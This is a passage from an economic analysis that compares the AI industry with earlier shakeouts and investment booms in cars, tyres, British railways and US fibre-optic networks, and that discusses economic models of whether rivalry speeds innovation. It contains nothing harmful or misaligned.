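The third kind did well only if the founders came from a successful company or built directly on what they had learned there. Four early Detroit companies, Olds, Buick, Cadillac and Ford, produced 41 descendants, including companies founded by people who had worked for their former employees. Those 41 included ten of the next twelve Detroit companies to join the industry's leaders. Being in Detroit was no help by itself, since none of the inexperienced companies there lasted more than ten years as an independent firm.

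Television favoured existing firms even more. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, found that the few companies that came to dominate the industry had made radios first. Making and selling televisions was much like making and selling radios.

### Do pioneers win?

These findings seem to conflict with those of Golder and Tellis (1993). *Pioneer Advantage* used historical records to trace 500 brands in 50 product categories, and found that 47% of pioneers failed and that pioneers' average market share was only 10%. The firms that led each market during its early growth did much better, and they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Earlier studies made pioneers look stronger, partly because they surveyed surviving companies, some of which wrongly reported being first.

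Klepper's data include the companies that died, so that criticism doesn't apply to them. Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of "early". Golder and Tellis asked how the first seller did, whereas Klepper's earliest group of car makers has 219 members and spans ten years. Ford entered in 1903, eight years after the industry began, so it was far from first but still in Klepper's earliest group. It can therefore be true both that the first company often fails and that most of the companies that enter after the leaders have grown large fail too.

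A pioneer can also survive but lose its lead. Goodrich made the first American car tyre in 1896 and had 21% of the market in the 1900s, when Goodyear had 4%. By the 1920s Goodrich had 7% and Goodyear had 29%.

OpenAI may be in a similar position. It opened the market for chatbots and has since fallen behind Anthropic in revenue. But ChatGPT was only four years old in late 2026, and the car makers' survival rates did not begin to diverge until about year seven. The divergence may come earlier in AI, since shakeouts have tended to come sooner in industries with rapid technological progress. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so its success is weak evidence about whether a lab founded in 2027 could catch up.

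### Which AI companies have already gone

Few well-known AI labs have gone bankrupt. Others have lost their staff to larger companies or stopped trying to build frontier models. The table also includes Groq, a chip designer that runs a small cloud service.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection AI | Microsoft hired most of the staff, including two of the three founders, and licensed the models |
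| June 2024 | Adept | Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Google rehired the two founders and licensed the technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion |
| September 2024 | Aleph Alpha | The German lab turned from building large general models to helping organisations use AI |
| Early 2025 | 01.AI | The Chinese lab stopped training the largest models |
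| December 2025 | Groq | Nvidia licensed the technology and hired the founder and other senior staff |
| February 2026 | xAI | SpaceX bought the lab, which had merged with the social network X in 2025 |

In the car industry, only about 6% of companies left the industry through a merger or by selling to another car maker. AI companies' most valuable assets are often their researchers, and a richer rival can hire them without buying the company. Such deals reduce the number of independent labs, but they look quite different from the defaults in the fragility argument because the knowledge stays in use and investors often recover at least some of their money.

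New labs have also kept appearing. Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, much as Olds and Ford employees started car companies. So it isn't clear that the number of labs has peaked. Beraja and Buera studied 155 digital and AI industries in the United States, such as consumer payments and deep learning, and found that the number of active firms had peaked only recently in almost all of them. In the typical industry, a large firm was 40 times the size of a small one, compared with 33 times in the car industry at its peak. Under their model, a shakeout is likely. But their data cover venture-backed companies, so they are a poor guide to competition from AI teams inside Google or Meta.

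Among neoclouds, a shakeout is still mostly a prediction. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* discusses how many of these young companies the market, and Nvidia, can support. The one big merger attempt failed in October 2025, when shareholders of Core Scientific, a data-centre owner, rejected CoreWeave's offer. A year later, neoclouds' credit was under strain, but their sales were growing fast. Asianet Newsable reports that third-quarter revenue rose 168% in a year at CoreWeave and 571% at its competitor Nebius. The hedge fund manager Eric Jackson told his followers that he did not expect every neocloud to survive, but said those with the most capital could become much bigger than investors imagined.

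Neoclouds depend on a handful of customers, who can cause a shakeout without spending less overall. By November 2025, Microsoft had promised neoclouds more than $60 billion, including about $23 billion to the British company Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). Microsoft has since cut its number of suppliers. If a customer splits the same $60 billion among four companies instead of eight, the average contract doubles, and the other four have to find new customers for data centres they may have already started. Reliability will probably affect which suppliers a customer keeps. Microsoft spent less than planned with another neocloud, Iren, because Iren was late in bringing capacity into service.

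### Which explanation fits AI

Klepper's explanation fits AI labs best, because a lab with more customers can afford to train a better model. Klepper treats higher quality as a lower cost per unit of quality, so the calculation is the same. The labs that gave up also tended to do so because of the cost of training. Adept, for example, said its original plan would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money for its models.

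However, labs don't yet spend in proportion to their sales, let alone to the square of their sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. If both labs' research were equally productive, Anthropic would spend nearly three times as much on it under Klepper's formula. Yet OpenAI's total costs that quarter were about $23.5 billion and Anthropic's about $17.6 billion. OpenAI's investors are paying for research because they expect the company to win customers. As long as investors keep paying, a lab can stay in the race with fewer sales than its research would normally require. If they stop, differences in sales will matter much more, and labs could leave in quick succession.

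The model also assumes that followers copy the large firm's research one period late. If copying were instant, that research would lower everyone's costs equally and give the large firm no advantage. Open-weight developers that stay a few months behind at a fraction of the cost are closer to instant copying than any tyre maker was. If more customers are satisfied with an AI model that is a few months old, the market can support more labs, although the followers may not earn much.

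A single invention that raised the efficient size of firms is a less convincing explanation. Nvidia's chips make very large data centres worthwhile, but Nvidia sells them to anyone who can pay and helps its customers use them, as the Banbury mixer's manufacturer did. For neoclouds, the advantages of size are probably cheaper borrowing and better access to electricity.

The dominant-design theory predicts that new firms rush in before an industry settles on a design, but in AI the rush came afterwards. Most labs use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the main rush of new labs followed ChatGPT's release in 2022. Supporters of the theory could reply that the design that matters is the product, which is still changing from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out long tasks. If so, the shakeout the theory predicts hasn't started.

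The AI industry could also resemble the laser industry, with separate markets, such as coding, video and medicine, each supporting its own specialists. Many more companies could then survive for a while. But general-purpose models keep getting better at specialists' work, and the laser makers' 35 years of growth ended when one product began to replace the others.

### Does a rich parent help?

Companies with other profitable businesses have two advantages in AI. First, they can borrow more cheaply. If a hyperscaler pays 5% interest and a neocloud pays 10%, borrowing $8.2 billion to build a campus costs the neocloud an extra $410 million a year. Second, they already have customers. Google can put a new model into its search engine and office software the day it is ready, so in Klepper's terms it starts with a large q, while a new lab has to build its user base gradually.

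It is less clear that these advantages match the ones earlier survivors got from experience. Existing firms that entered the car industry did better if they came from a closely related trade, which suggests that knowledge mattered as well as money. Founders who had run another business also did better than inexperienced ones, even though their new companies had no parent company to fund them. Some of these founders were presumably rich, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of money.

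Among AI companies, wealth has predicted survival better than it has predicted who leads the field. Meta and Amazon have far more money than any independent lab but have not led. OpenAI and Anthropic have led without a profitable business of their own, though they relied heavily on the hyperscalers' money and data centres. Founders' backgrounds do not distinguish the winners either. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all had founders from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, and none remained a contender at the frontier.

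xAI shows both what a parent can provide and what it can't. SpaceX gave it access to far more capital, but its AI unit now also rents computing to Anthropic, so it earns money even when customers prefer a rival's model.

A wealthy owner can also mismanage a good position. U.S. Rubber, a footwear company, entered the tyre industry by acquisition in 1905 and became one of its four leaders. From 1917 it tried to centralise control of its separate tyre businesses, which caused severe management problems, and its market share fell from 11.3% that year to 6.6% in 1929. It outlived most of the 278 firms that were making tyres in 1922, but Goodyear and Firestone took the lead.

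## What railway and telecoms booms left behind

People who expect an AI bust often compare it with the busts in British railways in the 1840s and American fibre-optic networks around 2000. In both cases, most investors lost money and the public kept a network it still uses. It is less clear whether those booms were worth their cost, or whether an AI bust would leave as much behind.

### Britain's railways

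In 1843, just over 40 British railway companies ran an average of 36 miles of track each, and most had little competition. Then good harvests, low interest rates and rising dividends set off a rush to build. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament, mainly so that the company could force landowners to sell, so the number of Acts passed each year is a measure of the boom. The table combines figures from two papers by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The Railway Mania* (2012).

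| Year | New miles authorised | Miles in service | Revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Promoters never built about a third of the railways that Parliament authorised, but the network still tripled in seven years. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, cite estimates that construction spending was 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. Nearly all the money came from private individuals. At the peak they invested about £44 million a year, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million.

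The new lines cost more than their promoters had promised and earned less. Investors expected to pay about £20,000 a mile and collect at least £2,000 a mile in yearly revenue. Actual costs were usually 50–100% higher, and revenue on the new lines was mostly £1,000–1,500 a mile. The East Anglian Railway's promoters forecast a yearly profit of 7.7% of the construction cost. In 1855, after years of service, its total revenue, before expenses such as coal and staff, was 3.7% of what the line had cost.

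Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Dividends rose from 4.7% of invested capital in 1843 to 7% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë, who had put most of a small inheritance into one company, wrote that her £50 shares had reached £120 but were now worth £20. That company belonged to George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, who had stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko disputes the popular view that fraud like Hudson's caused the crash. He argues that false accounts only hid the losses for a while, since profits also fell sharply at honest, well-run companies.

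### Why railways built lines that lost money

Campbell and Turner measured how much the new lines duplicated old ones. Using the timetables of 1843 and 1850, they removed each stretch of track from the network in turn and calculated whether passengers could still reach their destinations by rail. The share of 1843 stretches with no substitute fell from 67% in 1843 to 18% in 1850.

The London and South Western Railway had a monopoly on the 80-mile journey from London to Southampton in 1843. By 1850, passengers could take the Great Western as far as Basingstoke and use the South Western only for the last 32 miles, which added eight miles to the trip. Such competition helped to push fares down. Passenger numbers grew by 180% during the 1840s but passenger receipts by only 109%, so the average passenger brought in a quarter less.

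Established companies therefore had a reason to build a line they expected to lose money on if they would lose even more by letting a rival build it. Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. They estimated how much competition the companies of 1843 would have faced by 1850 if they had done nothing, only merged, or both merged and built, as they actually did. They would have faced the most competition by doing nothing and faced the least by merging and building. The companies most threatened by competitors also built the most.

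However, companies that faced less competition did not necessarily make more money. One large company, the York and North Midland, earned a 10.1% return on its old network in 1850 and lost 0.3% on its new one. The new lines may still have been worth building if they protected the old ones, but nobody can observe what the old ones would have earned without them. Campbell and Turner also found that larger companies had higher returns, but they had complete profit figures for only 17 companies, and the large ones may have started with better routes.

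In *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, McCartney (2024) rejects the defence altogether. He argues that established companies began the expansion themselves in 1843–44, and that shareholders supported it because they made money on the new shares the companies offered them. The dates support this account of the boom's start, since nobody in 1843 could have been responding to the many proposals of 1845. But by autumn 1845 an estimated 1,263 new railways were preparing plans for Parliament, so the threat had become real. Rivalry is therefore a better explanation for why established companies kept building than for why they started.

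The railway companies later escaped much of the competition by merging. Several large companies and some smaller ones combined to form the London and North Western Railway, which by the end of 1850 had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England. Some buyers took over a smaller line by guaranteeing its shareholders a fixed dividend, then had to subsidise it from their other lines when traffic was lower than expected. The mergers put many parallel routes under the same owner. In 1850, 68% of the established companies' routes had an alternative by rail, but only 34% had one owned by another company.

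The public gained cheaper travel and a network that reached many more towns, although the new lines tended to run through less populous districts. It also got a badly planned network. A Railway Board had tried to coordinate the proposals, but Parliament ignored more than a third of its recommendations, and the board lasted only until July 1845. The historian William Quinn says that the resulting inefficiency still causes problems, according to Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*

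### America's fibre-optic networks

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the American telecoms boom, which began in 1997, to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local and long-distance telephone markets to new competitors, and better optical equipment let one glass fibre carry many more signals.

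Executives at WorldCom and its internet division, UUNET, said for years that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is nearly 13-fold growth a year. In May 2000, one of these executives predicted that traffic would grow at least a million-fold over the next five years. It was actually doubling about once a year, which would make it 32 times larger in five years.

Listed telecoms companies raised their yearly capital investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. By 2002, only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. Unused fibre is a poor measure of wasted money, because much of the cost of a network is in digging the trench and getting permission to dig it. Once a company has paid for those, it will lay many more fibres than it needs, since the extra ones are cheap.

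Digging several trenches along the same street is harder to justify. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who recalled companies in Washington laying fibre next to lines buried a month earlier. The mayor eventually suspended trenching to keep traffic moving.

But there was probably less duplication between cities than the companies' maps suggested. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that companies owned from those they leased or swapped. If two companies each build 10,000 miles and let each other use 5,000 of them, each can advertise a 15,000-mile network, so customers and investors see 30,000 miles where only 20,000 exist. The study found signs of strategic over-expansion when it included the swaps and leases, but none in the networks that companies physically built.

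The fibre boom is therefore better evidence of the harm a wrong forecast can do than of wasteful rivalry. A monopolist who believed WorldCom's numbers would also have laid far too much fibre. Rivalry may still have helped the forecast spread, because a cautious company risked losing customers and investors to one that promised enough capacity for the expected traffic.

The companies had borrowed heavily, and when investors lost confidence in 2000, many couldn't refinance. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* lists Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks among the bankrupt. WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, owed about $41 billion when it failed in July 2002. Its creditors took over the reorganised company, renamed MCI, and the telephone company Verizon bought it in 2006. A Singaporean state-owned company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had owed about $12 billion,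 for $250 million.

Satellite networks sold even more cheaply. Investors had put around $6 billion into Iridium, a satellite phone company, and private buyers got it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to the Australian site Caslon. The new owners could offer calls at prices too low to have ever repaid the original investors. Shedding debt didn't always make a business viable, though. McLeodUSA, a local carrier, went bankrupt in 2002 and again in 2005, according to Caslon.

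Fibre suited this kind of recovery because it lasts for decades, costs little while unused, and can carry more traffic when owners replace the equipment at each end. If traffic doubled every year, a network using 2.7% of its fibre would take about five years to fill, or longer if that equipment improved.

### The case for useful bubbles

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has argued that industrial bubbles are less harmful than financial ones and may even be good. The economist Carlota Perez developed a fuller theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), in which speculators pay for a new technology's infrastructure during a frenzy, a crash follows, and the technology then spreads through the economy over a longer and steadier period. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argued in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that speculation can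 pay for experiments whose returns are too uncertain for a prudent investor. He considers a bubble much less dangerous if it produces useful assets and if shareholders rather than banks bear the losses.

The theory depends on investments being worth more to society than they earn for investors. Competitors copy good ideas and drive prices down, so most of the benefit goes to customers. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

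Suppose a railway line costs £100,000 and will earn its owners £80,000, but is also worth £50,000 more to passengers than they pay. Prudent investors won't fund it, although it would leave society £30,000 better off. In a bubble, investors fund it anyway. If they also fund a parallel line that costs £100,000, earns £10,000 from new traffic and is worth another £20,000 to passengers, society loses £70,000 on the second line and £40,000 on the boom as a whole. Nordhaus's average is little help in judging the second line, which is not an innovation.

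The best statistical evidence for the theory comes from start-ups. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compares start-ups that first received venture capital in hot markets with those first funded in quieter times. The hot-market companies were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents, and more citations to those patents. If investors had simply become careless, the survivors should have been no better than usual. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful money makes investors more willing to try unusual ideas.

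This is a good argument for funding many small experiments, since an investor can stop after the first few million dollars if an idea doesn't work. It applies to a new AI lab with an unfamiliar approach, but much less to a company's tenth data centre, on which the company spends billions and learns little that it didn't learn from the ninth.

### What the favourable examples leave out

A boom deserves credit only for building what investors wouldn't have built otherwise, or for building things sooner. Britain already had its main lines before 1844, and more cautious investors would presumably have built the best of the remaining routes. Quinn and John Turner judge the railway mania "much too wasteful to be considered useful" in *Democratising Speculation* (2020), a chapter of their history of bubbles.

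The railway mania of the 1830s did much better. It was also wildly speculative and its share prices crashed, but investors who held on eventually made money, as Odlyzko (2010) explains in *This time is different*. Another British railway mania in the 1860s was a disaster for investors. Even within one technology, the benefits probably depended partly on what was left to build, since the 1830s lines formed the main routes of the network, while later ones had to serve smaller places or compete for existing traffic.

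Damage outside the industry also counts against the argument that bubbles are useful. The United States fell into recession in 2001, after the dot-com and telecoms booms ended. Quinn finds some reassurance in the 1840s, when banks had mostly avoided railway shares and the crash did limited harm to the rest of the economy. That comparison is less reassuring for AI, which increasingly relies on debt.

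People also tend to choose examples from booms that left something behind. Around 2000, European mobile companies spent roughly €100 billion on licences to use radio frequencies for 3G phones. Odlyzko ranks this alongside American long-distance fibre as one of the era's two biggest investment disasters, yet hardly anyone cites it as a useful bubble, because the licence payments built nothing. (Governments received the money, so it was a transfer more than a waste.)

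The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* mentions canals, railways, the 1920s and the dot-com era as cases where transformative technology came with excessive investment and a correction. A list of such cases can't show how often a technology spreads without this pattern.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch avoided this mistake in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They started with major technologies from the previous 150 years, whether or not investors had lost their heads over them, and then asked which ones had produced bubbles. Many had not. Bubbles were more likely when

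- nobody knew how the technology would make money
- investors could buy shares in companies devoted to it
- inexperienced investors were entering the market
- the technology made a good story.

None of these conditions measures how valuable a technology is or how much capital it needs, which makes it hard to argue that important technologies require bubbles. But Goldfarb and Kirsch set out to explain why bubbles happen, so their comparison doesn't establish whether bubbles made technologies arrive sooner.

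### How large the AI build-out is

The most cited estimate of the AI boom's size is Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion in American investment from 2025 to 2032, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026. The table compares his March and September figures for several build-outs as average yearly shares of American GDP. The later historical figures come from CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* and Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

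| Build-out | March version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | just over 1% |
| Telecoms | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI (projected) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The figure for electrification halved in six months, although electrification itself had not changed, so small differences between these numbers mean little. AI ranks first among American booms in both versions, but British railway construction averaged 5.7% of GDP from 1846 to 1848.

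Goldman Sachs puts American AI investment in 2026 at just under $600 billion, or a little under 2% of GDP. That is less than half of the $1.3 trillion a year that Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires on average. He projects that 183 gigawatts of data centres will be added to the 57 already installed, which would more than quadruple capacity, whereas Britain's railways tripled.

Much of this may never be built. Parekh cites an October estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned American data centres were credible. Lenders had also pulled back. Companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. Cancelled projects would disappoint chipmakers and builders, but they would save investors from some of the waste seen in the railway boom. Odlyzko notes that in 1850 railway companies were still spending heavily on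 half-finished lines because a small return seemed better than none.

Some AI-related shares have already fallen as far as railway shares did. The Week reports that by early December 2026, Oracle and CoreWeave were each down 70% from their peaks, and Nvidia was down 38%.

### What would outlast the companies

Rails and fibre could stay useful for years before customers needed them, but AI chips become obsolete much sooner. Suppose a boom leaves twice as much capacity as customers want. If demand then grows 50% a year, it will match capacity in less than two years, while most of the chips are still useful. If demand grows 10% a year, it will take more than seven years, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then. An AI bust would therefore leave the public with much more of value if demand kept growing quickly, but that is also when a bust is least likely.

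Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical AI campus, and buildings and power make up the rest. If that split holds for the whole projected build-out, the buildings and power, which last longer, would come to about $3.4 trillion, or 1.2% of GDP a year, slightly more than the entire telecoms boom in the September figures. The AI boom could therefore lose most of its value within a few years and still leave behind a large amount of durable infrastructure.

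The power supply is probably the most valuable part. New grid connections can take years, and a substation can serve any chips that a later owner installs, or a factory if nobody wants the data centre. However, much of this equipment is in remote places because training doesn't need to be near customers, and a connection there may be worth little if AI companies no longer want it.

The buildings are less adaptable. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5–10 kilowatts, but a rack of current AI chips draws more than 100 and often needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres can't hold such racks without expensive changes, and today's buildings could become outdated in the same way. Lenders seem aware of this risk. When they provided $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion campus, with bonds that mature in 2049, Meta agreed to leases of only four years at a time but had to guarantee the campus a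 minimum value. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that if Meta leaves and the site sells for less, Meta must pay the difference.

A model's trained weights don't wear out, and copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 could keep running it if its developer closed. A bankrupt lab's closed models would belong to whoever bought its assets, and the buyer might withdraw them. Either way, the weights would quickly lose commercial value if other companies kept making better models. They would stay valuable for longer if the bust stopped new training, because the last models trained before it would then remain the best available.

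Know-how has survived the failure of individual companies well so far, because larger companies hired the staff. Published research and open-source software would also survive an industry-wide bust. But such a bust would do more damage to researchers' unwritten knowledge, such as how to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips, because fewer rivals would be hiring and teams might scatter into other work.

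## Does rivalry speed up innovation? Models and evidence from other industries

The argument that AI needs a race is partly about discovery, since it assumes that labs afraid of one another will find better methods sooner than a lab with no rivals. Building a second railway between two towns, by contrast, requires no discovery. Economists have debated whether rivalry speeds up innovation since the 1940s. Their answers depend mostly on how much a firm already earns, how easily others can copy it, and whether its rivals are trying different ideas.

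### What a firm gains from an invention

A monopolist gains less than a newcomer would from a better technology, because the monopolist already makes money from the old one. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved this for inventions that lower production costs.

Suppose customers buy 100 − p million units of a product at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist charges $80, sells 20 million units and makes $400 million. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, its best price is $75 and its profit rises by $225 million, to $625 million. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is $60 and sales are 40 million units. An outsider with the same invention can charge the producers a royalty of $10 a unit and collect $400 million. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

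Arrow's monopolist has no reason to fear newcomers. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviews a 1982 model by Gilbert and David Newbery in which a newcomer could patent the invention instead. In the example, a newcomer with the patent could sell at just under $60, take the whole market and make about $400 million, while the monopolist would make nothing. The patent is therefore worth $625 million to the monopolist, more than it is worth to the newcomer, so the monopolist will outbid it.

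| Possible inventor | Gain if the cost falls to $50 | Gain if the cost falls to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with no threat of entry | $225m | $1,625m |
| Newcomer or outside inventor | $400m | $2,025m |
| Monopolist that would otherwise lose its market | $625m | $2,025m |

The threatened monopolist loses its advantage if the invention is good enough. If the invention lowers the production cost to $10, the most profitable price is $55, which is less than it costs to make the product the old way. Competition from the old technology then no longer limits the newcomer's profit, so both firms would pay the same for the patent.

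Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the highest spender is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made success a matter of chance. If a rival is unlikely to succeed soon, a monopolist that invents first mostly replaces its own profits, so it invests less than the newcomer when the invention would make the old technology obsolete. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that if firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race, and the monopolist can buy the patent.

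The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that competition could discourage research. If rivals copy an invention at once and push its price down to cost, the inventor makes no profit from it. He also argued that competition leaves firms less money to spend on research, but Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) point out in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that this assumes firms can't easily raise money from outside. Frontier labs have raised enormous sums from outside, so they haven't needed monopoly profits to pay for research.

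Copying is a more serious problem for AI. Gilbert concludes that competition usually strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor has exclusive rights, and usually weakens it when others can use the same idea. AI labs fall somewhere between these two cases, because they can keep some methods secret but open-weight developers have repeatedly come within months of the best models.

### Several labs or one

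Rivals can also speed up discovery by trying more ideas. Suppose a lab that spends x billion dollars at the start of a project has a 0.1√x chance of success each year. Quadrupling the spending then only doubles the chance. A single lab that spends $1 billion has a 10% chance each year, so it takes ten years on average to succeed.

Four labs splitting the same $1 billion equally would each have a 5% chance of success a year. If their approaches are independent, the chances add up to 20% a year and the average wait is five years. (They add exactly if discovery can come at any moment, as these models assume.) But if all four labs use the same approach and would succeed at the same time, their combined chance is still 5% and the average wait is 20 years. If the four labs share two approaches equally, the wait is ten years, no better than with one lab.

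Rivalry may also attract more money. If each of the four labs has $1 billion, the wait falls to 2.5 years with independent approaches. With complete duplication, the wait is ten years, the same as with one lab, but society pays four times as much.

The benefit of dividing the money depends on diminishing returns within each lab. If the chance of success were proportional to the budget, four independent labs splitting the money would take as long as one lab with all of it. If a project needed at least $500 million to have any chance, four labs with $250 million each would never succeed. Splitting a budget therefore makes more sense for early research than for a training run that works only at a large scale.

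A single owner could also fund four teams with different approaches and get the same five-year wait. But its managers may close a project that looks unpromising to them, whereas a separate company can continue if it persuades just one investor. Teams with the same owner do have less reason to hide their failures from one another.

Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of approaches and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. He argued that every project should know the others' results, which competing firms would be reluctant to share. Suppose only one of ten possible approaches works, and a lab needs a year to test each. One lab takes 5.5 years on average to find the right one. Four labs that share their results and divide up the work take 1.8 years. Four labs that work in secret and choose their order at random take 2.5 years, because they repeat some of one another's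 failed tests. If they all try the approaches in the same order, they take 5.5 years, the same as one lab.

### When rivals choose their own budgets

In a patent race, each firm decides how much to spend, and only the first to succeed wins the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, found that adding firms makes each one spend less but still brings the expected date of discovery forward. As in Tullock's contest, a firm's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort, but here total effort also affects how soon someone wins.

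The table uses the same formula for success, with a prize of $9 billion and an interest rate of 5%. Each lab pays its whole budget at the start, and the four labs' approaches are independent.

| Arrangement | Total spending | Average wait | Present value of the prize, minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with one lab | $1.0bn | 10 years | $5.0bn |
| One owner with four labs | $0.8bn | 5.7 years | $6.2bn |
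| Four rival labs | $3.1bn | 2.9 years | $4.8bn |

The rivals halve the wait compared with one owner of the same four labs, but they spend four times as much. Each spends partly to win a prize that another lab would otherwise have won. If the discovery is worth no more to society than the prize, the race leaves society $1.4 billion worse off. If it is worth more than about $24 billion, getting it sooner justifies the extra spending.

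That threshold is nearly three times the prize, which is high but not absurd. Griffith and Van Reenen note that most studies find that the knowledge other firms gain from a firm's research is worth more than the profits they lose to it. This implies that firms in general do too little research. It doesn't establish whether the same is true of AI, where spending is unusually high and faster progress may also bring danger.

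Loury's conclusion that each firm spends less when it has more rivals depends on his assumption that firms pay for everything upfront. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) let firms pay year by year and stop when one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. If the formula applies to yearly spending instead of upfront spending, a firm with no rivals spends $113 million a year, while each of four rivals spends $162 million. When a rival wins, the firm loses the prize but also stops paying, so spending faster is less of a risk.

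AI labs are in both situations. A lab can quickly stop a research project that a rival has made pointless, as in Lee and Wilde's model, but it can't so easily stop paying for a data centre it has agreed to rent until the 2030s.

Neither model lets a firm pull ahead, because past research doesn't affect its current chance of success. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and colleagues studied races in which experience improves that chance. If enough research guarantees success, even a small lead can persuade the follower to give up, and the leader can then slow down. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat only has to block the others' wind. If luck matters enough for a follower to overtake, both firms have reason to keep going. The lead in AI has changed several times, so followers probably still think they can catch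 up.

### The inverted U

More competition can encourage equal firms to innovate while discouraging a firm that has fallen behind. Suppose two equal firms each make $40 million. If one gets ahead, it makes $100 million and the other makes nothing. Getting ahead is worth $60 million, and catching up is worth $40 million. If competition intensifies and equal firms make $10 million each, getting ahead is worth $90 million but catching up is worth only $10 million.

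In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined these incentives in one model. When competition is weak, followers catch up quickly and equal firms are slow to pull ahead, so firms in most industries are evenly matched and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already intense, more industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition therefore looks like an upside-down U.

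To test this, they used data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms listed in London, grouped into 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by firms' profits as a share of sales, after subtracting the cost of capital, and treated a lower margin as a sign of more competition. Innovation was highest when the margin was about 5%, close to the typical level in the data. On their estimated curve, an industry with a 13% margin would produce about 30% as many patents as it would at the peak, and with no margin it would produce about 56% as many.

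Innovation can change profit margins, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and interventions by Britain's competition authority. They still found an inverted U. They also found one when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

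Later studies gave mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen list supporting evidence from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa. But Hashmi (2013) found that competition reduced innovation in American data, and a Spanish study found that it increased innovation. Correa (2012) argued that the British result came from a badly specified model. He found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before 1982, when the United States set up a specialist court for patent appeals, and none afterwards.

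European firms that faced more competition from Chinese imports applied for more patents, while American firms in a similar position applied for fewer. One explanation is that American markets were already more competitive, which put them on the downward side of the inverted U, where more competition reduces innovation. This is plausible because national regulations still divided European markets in the 1990s. But the inverted U is consistent with either result, so the comparison is a weak test of it unless researchers can establish where each market started on the curve.

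Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that competition increases innovation more often than it reduces it. Griffith co-wrote the original study, though they discuss the contrary findings in their review.

The curve is little help in judging how many AI labs would be best. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so by this measure their market would look more than perfectly competitive. But they spend much of their money on research and new models, so a loss may mean that investors expect large profits later.

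### Would Intel have done better without AMD?

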